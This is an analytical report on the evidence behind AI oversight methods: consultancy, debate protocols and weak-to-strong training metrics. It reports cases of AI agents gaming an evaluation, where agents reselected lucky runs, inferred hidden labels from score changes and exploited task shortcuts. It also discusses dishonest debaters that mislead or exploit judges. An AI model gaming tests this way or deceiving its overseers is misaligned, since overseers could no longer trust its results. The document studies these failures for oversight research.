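In standard consultancy, the model is right in half the cases and wrong in the other half, which is useful for studying both. But a judge who always agrees with the model then scores only 50%, so a protocol that makes judges more sceptical can easily look like an improvement.

Suppose that judges in consultancy are right in 90% of cases where the model is right and 30% of cases where it is wrong. With a new protocol, these figures become 80% and 60%. The numbers are invented, but they show how much depends on the model's accuracy:

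| | Model right 50% of the time | Model right 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Judges in consultancy | 60% | 84% |
| Judges using the new protocol | 70% | 78% |
| Accepting every answer | 50% | 90% |

In the laboratory, the new protocol scores ten points higher than the other method. With a model that is right 90% of the time, it scores six points lower, and both methods are less accurate than accepting every answer. Judges who catch 60% of that model's errors would have to accept more than 93% of its correct answers to be more accurate than the model.

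The table assumes that judges behave the same way in both situations, which is probably false. People who know that a model is usually right have a reason to trust it that is missing from an experiment where the consultant is wrong half the time. Recchia and colleagues call for tests of "implicit consultancy", where overseers know or can guess what the model would say. For example, staff who must decide whether a capable model is telling the truth about being aligned may already expect that it is.

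They recommend open consultancy as a baseline and know of no published test in which debate or any other protocol beat it with human judges and a frontier model as the consultant. Their version of open consultancy is fairly lenient, since under the original definition researchers would also train the consultant to be convincing, which would make the baseline harder to beat.

### Asking people only about the doubtful cases

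People can still improve on a model that is more accurate than they are overall, if they concentrate on the cases where it is weak. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this at Google DeepMind by having human raters and an AI rater judge whether each of 1,918 sentences written by Gemini, the company's chatbot, was accurate. The AI rater, which had a search engine, was right on 87.7% of the sentences, and a majority vote of the human raters was right on 80.6%. On the 280 sentences about which the AI was least confident, however, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%.

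Using the human votes for those 280 sentences raised overall accuracy to 89.3%, or to 91.3% when the raters could also see the search results and quotations that the AI had found. The higher figure means over a quarter fewer errors than the AI made alone. However, the researchers chose the confidence threshold that worked best on these same sentences, so the results may slightly overstate the method's accuracy.

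The raters' accuracy depended heavily on what they saw. If they saw the AI's verdict together with its reasoning or its confidence, they did worse than unaided raters on sentences where the AI was wrong. Seeing only the evidence did not have this effect. In a later round, when the raters had had more practice, the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than working alone. A developer who relied on the 91.3% figure would have to keep remeasuring it as staff gained experience.

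The gain was also much smaller on other tasks. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) compared more than 420 laypeople with GPT-5-mini on questions from nine sources. Combining the two gave 69.3% accuracy on the eight sources used for this test, against 68.9% for the model alone, a difference the study was far too small to distinguish from chance. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of the questions, and the model's confidence was a poor guide to which ones these were. On the questions about detecting deception, which are the most relevant to a safety case, its confidence gave no indication of whether it was right.

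Xu and colleagues also showed people the model's two most likely answers, with explanations, on questions where its confidence was low. Human accuracy rose by 17 points when the model's top answer was right and by a statistically insignificant 5 points when it was wrong.

### Beyond multiple-choice questions

People who oversee deployed systems rarely get to choose between two answers. In *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight*, Zhou, Xi and colleagues (2026) studied a more realistic problem, in which someone wants a website but cannot describe it in detail or check the code. Their system divides the request into a tree of topics and asks simple questions about each. The user picks or ranks options, or replies that they don't know or don't care. The system uses the replies to revise its remaining questions, then writes a specification for the site.

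To score the result, the researchers wrote detailed specifications of real websites, treated these as the user's hidden wishes, and had a language model count how many of the wanted features appeared in the new specification. Over 37 test cases with GPT-5, the system captured 67% of these features, compared with 50% for ordinary conversation and 48% for OpenAI's coding tool Codex, which worked from the initial request alone.

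The paper's headline 54% improvement is a relative gain over ordinary conversation, from 36% to 55% of features captured with Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google's coding tool captured 46% without asking the user anything, so the gain over the model working alone was 9 points. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, that gain was only 2 points. With both models, consulting the user through ordinary conversation did worse than the coding tool alone.

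These figures come from users simulated by a language model that had access to the hidden specification. Only one real person tried the system, on ten cases, and the specifications improved as that person answered more questions. Because only the user knows what they want, the experiment measures how well the system draws out that knowledge. It provides little evidence about whether people would notice a mistake or a deliberate flaw in the model's work. Zhou and colleagues say that the framework is not meant for safety-critical uses that need stronger guarantees and expert oversight.

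### What a developer could cite

Average accuracy gives equal weight to rejecting a right answer and accepting a wrong one. In a safety case, the first mistake may matter much less. If a developer had discarded every answer that participants rejected in the first experiment by Recchia and colleagues, the error rate among the remaining answers would have been about 20% instead of 25%, but nearly a quarter of all the answers would have been discarded. So overseers who are no more accurate than the model overall can still be of some use as a filter. To show this, a study has to report participants' accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong answers. The number of model errors also matters. The second experiment had 106 participants, but GPT-4 made only twelve mistakes for them to find.

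At most, a study of this kind can show that particular people, using a particular method, were right more often than a particular model on questions with known answers. The results of Bowman et al. and Jain et al. support such a claim, but those of Recchia et al. do not. Even when participants clearly outperform the model, the result does not support the claim that people will recognise a deployed model's errors when it knows more than they do. Participants may have done better because they knew things the model did not, or because they prompted it better, and neither advantage is likely to last as models improve.

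## What accuracy gains from debate show

Most sandwiching experiments give a person one model to question. Debate adds a second model with an incentive to expose the first one's mistakes. Researchers usually report debate's value as a gain, which is the judge's accuracy after debate minus the accuracy of the same kind of judge in consultancy or without help. A gain can be large because debate works well or because the alternative works badly, and both are common in published results.

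### One experiment, two gains

Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, had language models debate questions about science-fiction stories from QuALITY, which Bowman's team had also used. The judges could not read the stories. Each question had two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%.

| | Human judges | Model judges |
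|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |
| Gain over judge alone | 28 points | 28 points |
| Gain over consultancy | 10 points | 22 points |

Measured against consultancy, debate appears to help models twice as much as it helps people, mostly because the model judges did so badly in consultancy. In his 2024 talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael says that the model judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that always believed the consultant would have scored 50%, only slightly below the model judge's 54%.

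Neither gain shows whether debate is more accurate than asking a well-informed model. Model judges that could read the whole story were right 92.5% of the time, so someone who accepted an honest model's answer would probably have done better than the human judges of debates, provided the model had access to the text. Debate is meant for situations where nobody can count on the model to be honest, but a developer whose model is usually right would still need to compare debate with open consultancy.

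### Judges who could not read the story

Alicia Parrish and colleagues ran the earliest experiments on these stories in two 2022 studies and found that one or two rounds of debate did not help people answer the hard questions.

Michael and colleagues had more success a year later with longer debates between people. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies, a statistically significant difference. When GPT-4 argued instead of people, however, judges were right in 78% of debates and 80% of consultancies, and the difference was not statistically significant.

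GPT-4 debated poorly, but it was also bad at misleading judges as a consultant, which made consultancy a harder baseline for debate to beat. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time, compared with 13% for GPT-4. Judges were more accurate when GPT-4 argued for the wrong answer (87%) than when it argued for the right one (74%).

Khan and colleagues used stronger models and improved their arguments by generating 16 versions of each and keeping the one that another model found most persuasive. With human judges, this restored the ten-point gain over consultancy. They also found that judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as consultants did. This fits the hope that the truth is the easier side to argue in a debate. Khan and colleagues call this weak evidence for that hope, and note that earlier training had inclined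 their models toward honesty, so deceptive models might behave differently. Going further and using debate to train models may change the result again.

For a safety case, the judge's confidence may be as useful as average accuracy, because a developer can discard low-confidence verdicts. In one version of the experiment by Khan and colleagues, judges were at least 75% confident on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those. The result from Michael and colleagues was less reassuring, because judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time.

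### Finding evidence and checking it

Debaters in these experiments could quote from the story, and software marked the quotations as genuine. Khan and colleagues say that without this tool, a dishonest debater could have invented a different story and the judge could not have detected it. The judge's answer therefore often depended on whether a debater quoted the right passage.

The judges' mistakes support this reading. Michael and colleagues found that 52% of the mistakes in human consultancies involved a judge failing to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In a debate, the opponent can quote that evidence. In the study by Khan and colleagues, judges of debates most often went wrong because the honest debater had argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotations. The opponent seems to have helped by showing the judge the relevant passage. The gain did not come from showing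 the judge more text, since human debates revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, compared with 5.8% for consultancies.

Part of the early gain therefore came from evidence retrieval, and does not show that judges had become better at checking an argument. Retrieval can still be valuable, because a reviewer cannot read a million lines of code, and a critic that points to the faulty line saves a long search. But the reviewer then has to recognise the fault, which takes expertise that the judges in the story debates did not need.

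Kenton and colleagues tested this on tasks that hid nothing from the judge. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* notes that judges still did better in debate than in consultancy when the consultant had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. The gains were smaller than on the hidden stories, and debate did not consistently beat a judge who answered the question directly. The comparison with a judge working alone matters to a developer because debate adds nothing to oversight if the judge would have done as well without it.

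### When the critic is better than the judge

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (May 2026), Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal looked for the conditions under which debate helps a judge who can see everything. One model, the proposer, solves a problem and defends its solution. The same model, acting as a critic, decides whether it agrees and argues for its view. A weaker model then judges whether the solution is correct. They compared debate with open consultancy, where the proposer defends its solution without a critic.

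The problems came from two sets with reliable answer keys. One has 976 competitive programming problems, and the other has 120 logic puzzles from ARC-AGI-2, in which a model has to work out the rule that turns one grid into another.

Elasky and colleagues measured the judges' verdicts with **macro-F1**, the plain average of two F1 scores, one for the verdict "correct" and one for "incorrect". Each F1 score combines how often the judge is right when giving that verdict with the share of cases deserving the verdict that receive it. F1 is 2*h*/(2*h* + *f* + *m*), where *h* is the number of hits, *f* the number of false alarms and *m* the number of misses.

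Macro-F1 is useful because a judge can have high accuracy even if it accepts every solution. Suppose 70 out of 100 solutions are correct and the judge accepts all 100. Its accuracy is 70%. Its F1 is 140/170, or about 0.82, for "correct" but zero for "incorrect", because it never identified a wrong solution. Its macro-F1, the average of the two, is therefore only 0.41.

The table below gives the results for the five pairings of debater and judge. The last column shows how often judges who reached the right verdict had checked something themselves, such as by tracing the code, instead of repeating the transcript.

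| Debater / judge | Task | Gain in macro-F1 over consultancy | Wrong solutions accepted, as a share of all solutions (consultancy → debate) | Judge checked for itself (consultancy → debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B / Qwen3.5-35B | Code | 14.0 points | 16.0% → 8.7% | 99% → 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 points | 18.3% → 8.3% | 88% → 91% |
| Opus 4.6 / Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 points | 27.7% → 18.5% | 100% → 100% |
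| gpt-oss-120B / gpt-oss-20B | Code | 1.4 points, not significant | 13.5% → 13.5% | 82% → 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 points, not significant | 13.3% → 14.9% | 67% → 53% |

Elasky and colleagues put the gains for the three successful pairings at 7 to 16 points. The low end is 7 because the first pairing's gain fell to 7.3 when they simplified the judge's instructions. For the other two pairings, the study was large enough to rule out gains of more than about 3 to 5 points, but not smaller ones.

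They explain the split with two conditions. The critic must be better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones than a judge that sees only the problem and the solution. The judge must also treat the critic's objections as claims to check. Both conditions held in the three pairings that gained accuracy and failed in the two that did not. In the gpt-oss pairing, the critic was slightly worse than the unaided judge, and the judge mostly stopped checking once it had a critic.

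The fact that checking an answer is easier than producing one does not explain when debate helped, though people have long hoped debate would succeed for that reason. The debater was better at judging solutions than at finding them in all five pairings, but debate helped in only three. A model can be good at checking without being any better at it than its judge.

Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument made no measurable difference. More computing power alone did not explain the benefit, at least on the programming problems. Adding a second consultant with its own solution did not significantly help the larger Qwen judge and made the smaller one less accurate.

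The successful judges scored within three points of the critic's own macro-F1. In effect, they gained the critic's ability to spot errors but little beyond it. This is reassuring only if the critic is honest, which cannot be assumed in a safety case for a possibly deceptive model.

### How a gain shrinks while debate stays the same

Elasky and colleagues also reran the judging of the debates and consultancies from the larger Qwen pairing, changing only the judge or its instructions. The original instructions told the judge to distrust the proposer's defence and work through an example, and the simpler ones left this out. The table gives macro-F1 multiplied by 100, with gains calculated before rounding.

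| Judge and instructions | Consultancy | Debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller judge, original | 69.2 | 83.3 | 14.0 |
| Smaller judge, simpler | 77.4 | 84.7 | 7.3 |
| Larger judge, original | 80.5 | 83.7 | 3.3 |
| Larger judge, simpler | 82.0 | 83.9 | 1.9 |

Debate's accuracy gain over consultancy falls from 14 points to a statistically insignificant 2 because judges do better with consultancy, while their accuracy with debate barely changes. A developer could therefore report a large gain, perhaps unintentionally, by choosing a weak judge or unhelpful instructions. Whatever the gain, a safety case has to limit the errors that remain after debate.

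According to the study's counts, between 11% and 24% of the solutions that judges accepted after debate were wrong, even in the three pairings where accuracy improved. If the verdicts are used as training rewards, accepting a wrong solution is more harmful than rejecting a correct one, because it rewards the model for flawed work.

Errors in the answer key can also distort a gain. In earlier experiments on BigCodeBench, a widely used set of programming tasks, two of the researchers found that after debate, judges accepted 90% of the solutions marked as wrong, compared with 30% when they saw only the solution. The team traced this to faulty tests and ambiguous instructions. Its automated check of all 1,140 tasks flagged problems in 57% of them. In one task, the instructions implied a list of ten dates but the test required nine, so a judge who accepted a sensible solution was counted as mistaken.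 Before citing a debate result, a developer would have to check that the answer key was correct.

### People who start with the wrong belief

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026), Carro, Mester and colleagues asked whether debate can correct what judges already believe. They wrote 100 pairs of statements about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft. In one pair, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the false one was that it had only funded exploratory research and then lost interest.

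Participants chose the statement they believed, either read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy acting as a consultant, and then chose again. The researchers roughly balanced the numbers of people with true and false general beliefs about the topic, for example about whether supersonic aircraft exist. Unlike the judges of the story debates, participants had no verified quotations to rely on.

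The main debate result comes from 92 of the 507 participants in the five experiments. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Nineteen switched from the wrong statement to the right one and four switched the other way, which is hard to explain as random changes of mind. The 80 people in consultancy became much more confident, but their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within what chance could produce.

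The size of debate's advantage again depends on whether we compare improvement or final accuracy. Debate beat consultancy by 19 points on improvement, but the debate group had started 10 points lower. The difference in final accuracy was only 9 points, which could easily be due to chance in groups of this size. Carro and colleagues report no direct test of debate against consultancy for their human judges.

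An accuracy of 57.6% also means that more than four in ten answers were wrong. With 92 participants, that accuracy is not clearly better than guessing, which would get half the answers right. Among people who began with a false general belief, accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, so most of them still chose the wrong statement after the debate.

Two other groups also read debates and answered individually before discussing the question with others. Their accuracy rose by 11 and 4 points, but neither gain was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Accuracy rose in all three groups, which supports the claim that debate helps people somewhat, but the headline figure comes from the group that improved most.

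The evidence that the benefit carries over to related questions is weaker still. Another 89 people read a debate about one question and then answered a different one on the same topic. They scored 58.4%, compared with 50.6% on the question they had answered beforehand. Carro and colleagues found no evidence that 58.4% was better than guessing (*p* = 1.0 after correction). They nevertheless suggest that the benefit transfers, because this group's final accuracy was almost the same as that of the 92 people who answered the question they had seen debated. But the uncertainty in that comparison runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better. The data are compatible with both a useful carry-over and none, so a developer could not cite them as evidence that correcting a judge on one question makes the judge more reliable on others.

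Combining judges' answers may help more. When the researchers sorted participants' answers into groups of three and took a majority vote, group accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. They formed these groups after collecting the answers. They did test discussion among participants directly, and it did not improve accuracy.

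### Mixed results for model judges

The model judges in the same study already answered most questions correctly without debate, so debate had little room to improve their accuracy. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, and three other commercial models showed no significant change. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% with debate, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and to 76.6% with consultancy. It was therefore about 2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, but about 6 points less accurate than on its own.

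Accuracy fell most clearly for the small open model Gemma-3-4b, from 72.3% to 47.5%. Much of the drop came from the order of the arguments. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the case for the true statement came first and 27.3% when it came second. Averaging over both orders hides this weakness, which a dishonest debater could exploit if it could choose when to speak.

Averages also hid opposite effects when the researchers told models to start with a true or false belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 86% to 99% with the true belief but fell from 17% to 6% with the false one, so its overall accuracy hardly changed. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved in both cases. Instructed beliefs may be a poor imitation of real ones, since the models were role-playing. Still, the debate safety case has to rule out systematic errors like GPT-5.2's, which a developer would miss by reporting only the average.

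Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it gives judges information they lack. This would explain why model judges gained so much when they could not read the story and so little here, where they probably knew the facts from training. Debate may also have helped people partly by supplying information, since they mostly did not know the facts even though the researchers had not hidden anything.

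### A check before deployment

Elasky and colleagues propose that developers run two tests before relying on debate. A developer would first collect a small sample of the intended tasks with known answers and measure how well the critic and the unaided judge each tell right answers from wrong ones. If the critic was clearly better, the developer would then examine whether the judge checks the critic's claims. Debate would be worth using only if both tests succeeded.

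This is more specific than citing a gain from someone else's experiment, because it concerns the developer's own models and tasks. It could also keep a developer from relying on a debate protocol that does nothing. It is still only tentative support for a safety claim. Elasky and colleagues stress that their condition rests on five pairings and call it a hypothesis. Both parts of the condition failed in the same two pairings, so the data cannot show whether one part alone would be enough. The pairings that gained also had the most capable models, so general ability may explain some of the difference. The figures on checking come from a language model that reviewed the transcripts, and no people confirmed its ratings.

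The condition also does not apply neatly to every kind of debate, because it assumes a critic that is free to agree, whereas Khan et al. and Carro et al. assigned each debater a side. Like the sandwiching experiments, the check also requires known answers, which a developer may not have for research proposals or long-term plans. Elasky et al. hope that debate will help with such tasks too, but they did not test this.

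Even a critic that passed the check could hold back objections in deployment, a danger that the debate safety case also leaves open.

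## What a performance-gap-recovered figure shows

Debate studies usually report a gain in percentage points. Studies of weak-to-strong training usually report the **performance gap recovered** (PGR), which is the share of the distance between a baseline score and a ceiling score that a method closes:

PGR = (method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

Suppose a small model labels questions with 60% accuracy, and a large model trained on those labels reaches 70%. Another copy of the large model, trained on correct labels, reaches 80%. The PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5, which some papers write as 50%.

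A PGR of 0 means the method matched the baseline, a PGR of 1 means it matched the ceiling, and a negative PGR means it did worse than the baseline. EleutherAI, a research group that repeated some of this work on open models, points out that a student that copied its weak teacher exactly, including the mistakes, would score 0.

Values above 1 are also possible, because the ceiling is only the score from one way of training on correct labels. In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) trained a small network on the weak teacher's internal activations to estimate whether each of the teacher's labels was right. They then trained students only on the labels it rated most likely to be right. Their largest student found the right move in chess puzzles 44.1% of the time, compared with 39.9% for the same model trained on an equal number of correct labels, a recovery of 110%. They attribute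 this result mostly to the choice of training puzzles, and partly to flaws in the answer key, since a chess engine often rated the teacher's supposedly wrong move higher than the official one.

### The original results

Burns and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023, using models from OpenAI's GPT-4 family. The largest model took about ten million times as much computing power to train as the smallest. The experiments covered three kinds of task. The language tasks were 22 standard datasets of questions with two possible answers, on subjects such as ethics, common sense and the sentiment of a text. In the chess task, the model had to find the best move. In reward modelling, it had to predict which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer.

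| Task | PGR after plain training on weak labels | What improved it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | Above 20% even with very weak supervisors, often above 50% for the largest students | An added confidence term: from about 25% to nearly 80% with the weakest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess | Near zero with the weakest supervisors, above 40% when supervisor and student were close in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size |
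| Reward modelling | About 10%, almost never above 20% | First training the student on the text of the replies, without the ratings: 10 to 20 points more |

Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, which is surprising because they were trained to imitate those supervisors. Burns and colleagues favour the explanation that a large model has already learned a good deal about the task, so the weak labels only have to indicate which task it is. The confidence term builds on this idea by reinforcing the student's own predictions, even when they contradict a label.

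However, the reward modelling result is the most relevant to a safety case and also the weakest. Developers use reward models to decide which behaviour training should strengthen, so a reward model that stays close to its weak supervisor passes most of that supervisor's mistakes on to the model it trains. None of the methods for improving the results worked in all three settings. The chain of models gave only small gains on language tasks and none on reward modelling, and the confidence term made smaller students slightly worse.

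EleutherAI found the basic effect on all 21 language datasets where the effect could be measured, using a student with 8 billion parameters and a supervisor with half a billion. The confidence term helped on 16 of the 21, but the average improvement was not statistically significant. Burns and colleagues had found the large improvement only with much bigger students, so the two results are consistent. A developer still could not quote "nearly 80%" as what the method generally achieves.

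Some of the available improvement also depends on knowing the correct answers. Burns and colleagues noticed that students often became more accurate early in training, then less accurate as they learned to copy the supervisor's errors. When the researchers used the correct answers to stop training at the best moment, PGR on language tasks rose by 15 points. They call this cheating and do not count it as a method.

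### How a high PGR can hide a high error rate

The ceiling can be far below 100%. If a method has a PGR of 0.97, a baseline of 60% and a ceiling of 80%, its accuracy is 60 + 0.97 × 20 = 79.4%, so it is wrong about one time in five.

Rearranging the formula gives the error rate directly:

error rate = (1 − ceiling) + (1 − PGR) × (ceiling − baseline)

In the example, the first term is 20% and the second only 0.6%. Raising the PGR from 0.97 to a perfect 1 would therefore remove 0.6 points of error and leave the other 20. If the PGR is at most 1, a developer can keep errors below a limit ε only if a model trained on correct labels would also stay within that limit. A method with a low PGR can still make few errors. With a PGR of 0.1, a baseline of 99% and a ceiling of 99.8%, it is right more than 99% of the time.

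Real results can be more extreme than this. In one mathematics experiment by Uzunoğlu and colleagues, on problems from a difficult American school competition, the student's accuracy rose from 10.9% to 22.0%, against a ceiling of 22.9%. They report this as 92.5% recovery. That is a good result for a method that was given no correct answers to these problems, but the student still got 78% of them wrong. The chess student with 110% recovery chose the wrong move more than half the time.

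Such studies are usually meant to measure how much a weak teacher's mistakes lower the student's performance, so it makes sense to leave out errors that correct labels would not have prevented. A safety case, however, has to count every error, whatever caused it.

### A two-point gain reported as 45%

PGR also makes small gains look larger than they are when the baseline is close to the ceiling. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, August 2026) describes work at Google DeepMind that trained a model by debate on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for the same training without a critic and 77.3% for training on the correct answers. Debate gained 2.1 points out of a 4.7-point gap, which the paper reports as 45% of the gap recovered.

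Debate reduced the error rate from 27.4% to 25.3%. Both "45% of the gap recovered" and "two points" describe this correctly, but the first sounds much larger. The paper calls the absolute effect small and puts more weight on accuracy holding up as training continued.

A small gap also makes the percentage unstable. The ceiling in this study comes from a single training run, and the lower end of its 95% interval is about 75.9%. The same 2.1-point gain would count as 66% recovered with that ceiling, but as 37% with a ceiling one point higher than the reported one. When there is no gap, PGR is meaningless. EleutherAI had to leave out four datasets on which the supervisor, the student and the ceiling model were all nearly perfect.

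A developer who cites a PGR should therefore give the three scores behind it and the uncertainty in each. A reviewer can work out the gain and the error rate from those scores, but not from the PGR alone.

### Different papers start from different baselines

Burns and colleagues use the weak supervisor's accuracy as the baseline. Kenton and colleagues use a strong model already trained with the weak judge, and Uzunoğlu and colleagues use the strong model before any training. Figures calculated from these baselines measure different things, and the same result can look completely different depending on which baseline a paper uses.

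| Result | Baseline | Method | Ceiling | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate training, measured from training without a critic | 72.6% | 74.7% | 77.3% | 45% |
| Debate training, measured from the weak judge's own accuracy | 66.7% | 74.7% | 77.3% | 76% |
| General-knowledge questions, measured from the untrained student | 73.8% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 12% |
| General-knowledge questions, measured from the weak teacher | 43.1% | 74.7% | 81.2% | 83% |

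The papers report the 45% and the 12%, and the other two figures can be calculated from accuracies given in the papers. It would be a mistake to compare the 45% for debate with the 10% that Burns and colleagues found for reward modelling, or to rank the methods by such numbers.

The bottom two rows concern a student with 13 billion parameters that was trained on randomly chosen labels from a teacher with 1 billion. The student scored 73.8% before this training, which is already a PGR of 81% when measured from the teacher's score. Training raised the PGR only to 83%, so weak supervision accounts for little of the apparent recovery. The original experiments may have a similar problem, at least for the largest models. Burns and colleagues found that these could do about as well as trained models on many language tasks after seeing just five examples with correct answers.

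The right baseline depends on the question. The supervisor's own accuracy is a natural place to start when asking whether people can get good work out of a model that knows more than they do. The untrained student or a simpler method is a better comparison if a developer wants to know whether a particular training method is responsible for the good work.

PGR also does not compare the weakly supervised student with a strong model trained only on the few correct labels available. In most of the original experiments, the weak supervisor had learned the task from correct labels, which could have been used to train the strong model directly. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds a second measure that makes this comparison. If the student does worse than the directly trained model, using the weak teacher wasted computing power, even if PGR is high.

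In *Accuracy Is Not Value*, Li and Cai (2026) analyse a student that learns from several supervisors at once. They show that the student can beat the combined labels it learned from without beating the best single supervisor or matching a student trained on correct labels. They also show that the supervisors' accuracy does not determine how well the student does. In one example, the supervisors have an average squared error of 5 in two different situations, but the student's error is lower than theirs in one (3) and higher in the other (6), because it can filter out only some kinds of mistake. The proofs cover simple linear students, not language models, but they are a good reason not to assume that a PGR will carry over to a new, equally accurate supervisor.

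### Nine agents working on one number

In April 2026, Anthropic published an experiment in which AI agents tried to raise PGR by themselves. It appeared as a news post, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), and a longer technical post, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues. The final PGR, 0.97, is among the highest reported for weak-to-strong training, so it is an obvious figure for a developer to cite.

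The weak teacher was a Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the strong student was one with 4 billion. Both are tiny by 2026 standards, which kept each training run under two hours. The main task was to decide which of two chatbot replies was better, similar to the reward modelling on which the 2023 methods had done badly. Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work, and their best PGR was 0.23.

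Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then took over. Each had its own workspace, a forum for sharing findings with the others, a store of shared code and access to a server that returned a PGR for any set of predictions it submitted. The agents could not see the correct labels. Each started from a different, deliberately vague suggestion, such as using the model's internal activations or reweighting the data, and then chose its own hypotheses and experiments. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, their best method reached a PGR of 0.97.

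Without the different starting points, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached only about three times the human result. A prescribed workflow also hurt their results, because it led them to start full training runs before testing ideas in low-compute experiments.

Many of their methods combined the teacher's labels with information already in the student model. One, which scored 0.78, prompted the untrained student to judge each pair of replies, using several wordings and both orders. It used the answers to estimate which of the teacher's labels were likely to be wrong, corrected those, trained the student on the result and then repeated the correction with the trained student. Another, which scored 0.75, kept only the half of the examples whose labels best matched how the student grouped similar texts. These ideas are sensible and a human researcher can follow them. Wen and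 colleagues say that understanding and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have.

### How the test set became a tuning set

Researchers normally compare versions of a method on one set of questions and keep another, the test set, for a final measurement. They do this because every score is partly luck. If someone tries many versions and picks the one with the highest test score, they have selected for luck as well as quality, and that score will be too high.

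Suppose that 100 equally good methods each have a true accuracy of 70%, and a researcher scores them all on 1,000 questions. Chance alone will move a typical score by about 1.4 points, and the luckiest of the hundred will come out around 3.6 points too high if their errors are independent. If the baseline and the ceiling are 12 points apart, this adds 0.3 to the winner's PGR without any real improvement. (The effect is smaller if the methods tend to make the same mistakes, as they probably would.)

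The agents could submit predictions for scoring as often as they liked, so Wen and colleagues acknowledge that "essentially our test set is a validation set", meaning a set used for tuning. In an extreme case, an agent trained many versions of a model that differed only in their random starting point, kept the one with the best score, used it to train the next generation and repeated the process. Agents also found they could learn some of the hidden answers by changing their predictions and watching how the score moved. Limiting submissions did not help much unless the limit was extremely strict, at around ten over hundreds of hours of work.

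Other tricks exploited the tasks themselves. On mathematics problems, one agent found that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher. On coding problems, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Anthropic says that the researchers detected and disqualified such entries. The researchers also chose the chat task for the main experiment because it was harder to game. But none of them had predicted the tricks, and the agents found new ones after each attempt to block the old ones.

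The test data included questions from different sources than the training data, which is part of the usual protection against methods that exploit patterns in a dataset. Wen and colleagues report that this was not enough on mathematics and coding, where such methods also did well on the questions from other sources because those questions contained the same patterns. They recommend testing on entirely new datasets.

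They took two of the leading methods from the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding, allowing changes to the methods' settings but not to the methods themselves.

| | Mathematics | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| Leading method | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| Second method | 0.75 | Below zero |

The leading method's 0.47 on coding was still double the best human-tuned result. The second method relied heavily on the untrained student's own answers, which were much less accurate for code, and the resulting student performed worse than the baseline.

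These results are better evidence than the 0.97, because the agents had not spent 800 hours searching for a high score on these datasets. They suggest that much of the improvement on the chat task was real, since luck on one dataset would not produce 0.94 on another. They also show how much a PGR can depend on the task. The leading method's PGR was about as high on mathematics as on chat but only about half as high on coding, so a developer who cited 0.97 as a general property of the method would have been wrong.

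### The trial on Claude Sonnet 4

The researchers also tried one of the agents' methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a commercial model, using Anthropic's training system and data on which replies people find helpful. The best version gained 0.5 points on a held-out evaluation, which was within the noise.

The two posts describe this trial differently. In the news post, Anthropic says the researchers tested the agents' "most effective method". In the technical post, Wen and colleagues call it one of the top-performing ideas and identify it as the label-correcting method, which had a PGR of 0.78. By this more specific account, the method that reached 0.97 has not been tried on a production model. Someone who read only the news post would think it had been tried and had failed. This matters for a safety case because reviewers need to know that the evidence for a method comes from testing that method,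 not a related one.

According to both posts, the trial was too limited to show that the approach fails on large models. The team tested only one idea and used a simple method to get the model's opinion, making it choose reply A or reply B immediately. The resulting preferences were too weak to correct the labels. They might have been more useful if the model could have reasoned before choosing, but nobody has tested this. Wen and colleagues suspect that they failed to draw out what the model knew, and do not see a fundamental obstacle.

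This is a reasonable defence of the research programme, because a gain of 0.5 points within the noise is compatible with a modest benefit, no benefit or slight harm. But the defence is not much use to a developer who wants to rely on the method. Wen and colleagues themselves conclude that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data the agents worked with.

### Setting the ceiling at a perfect score

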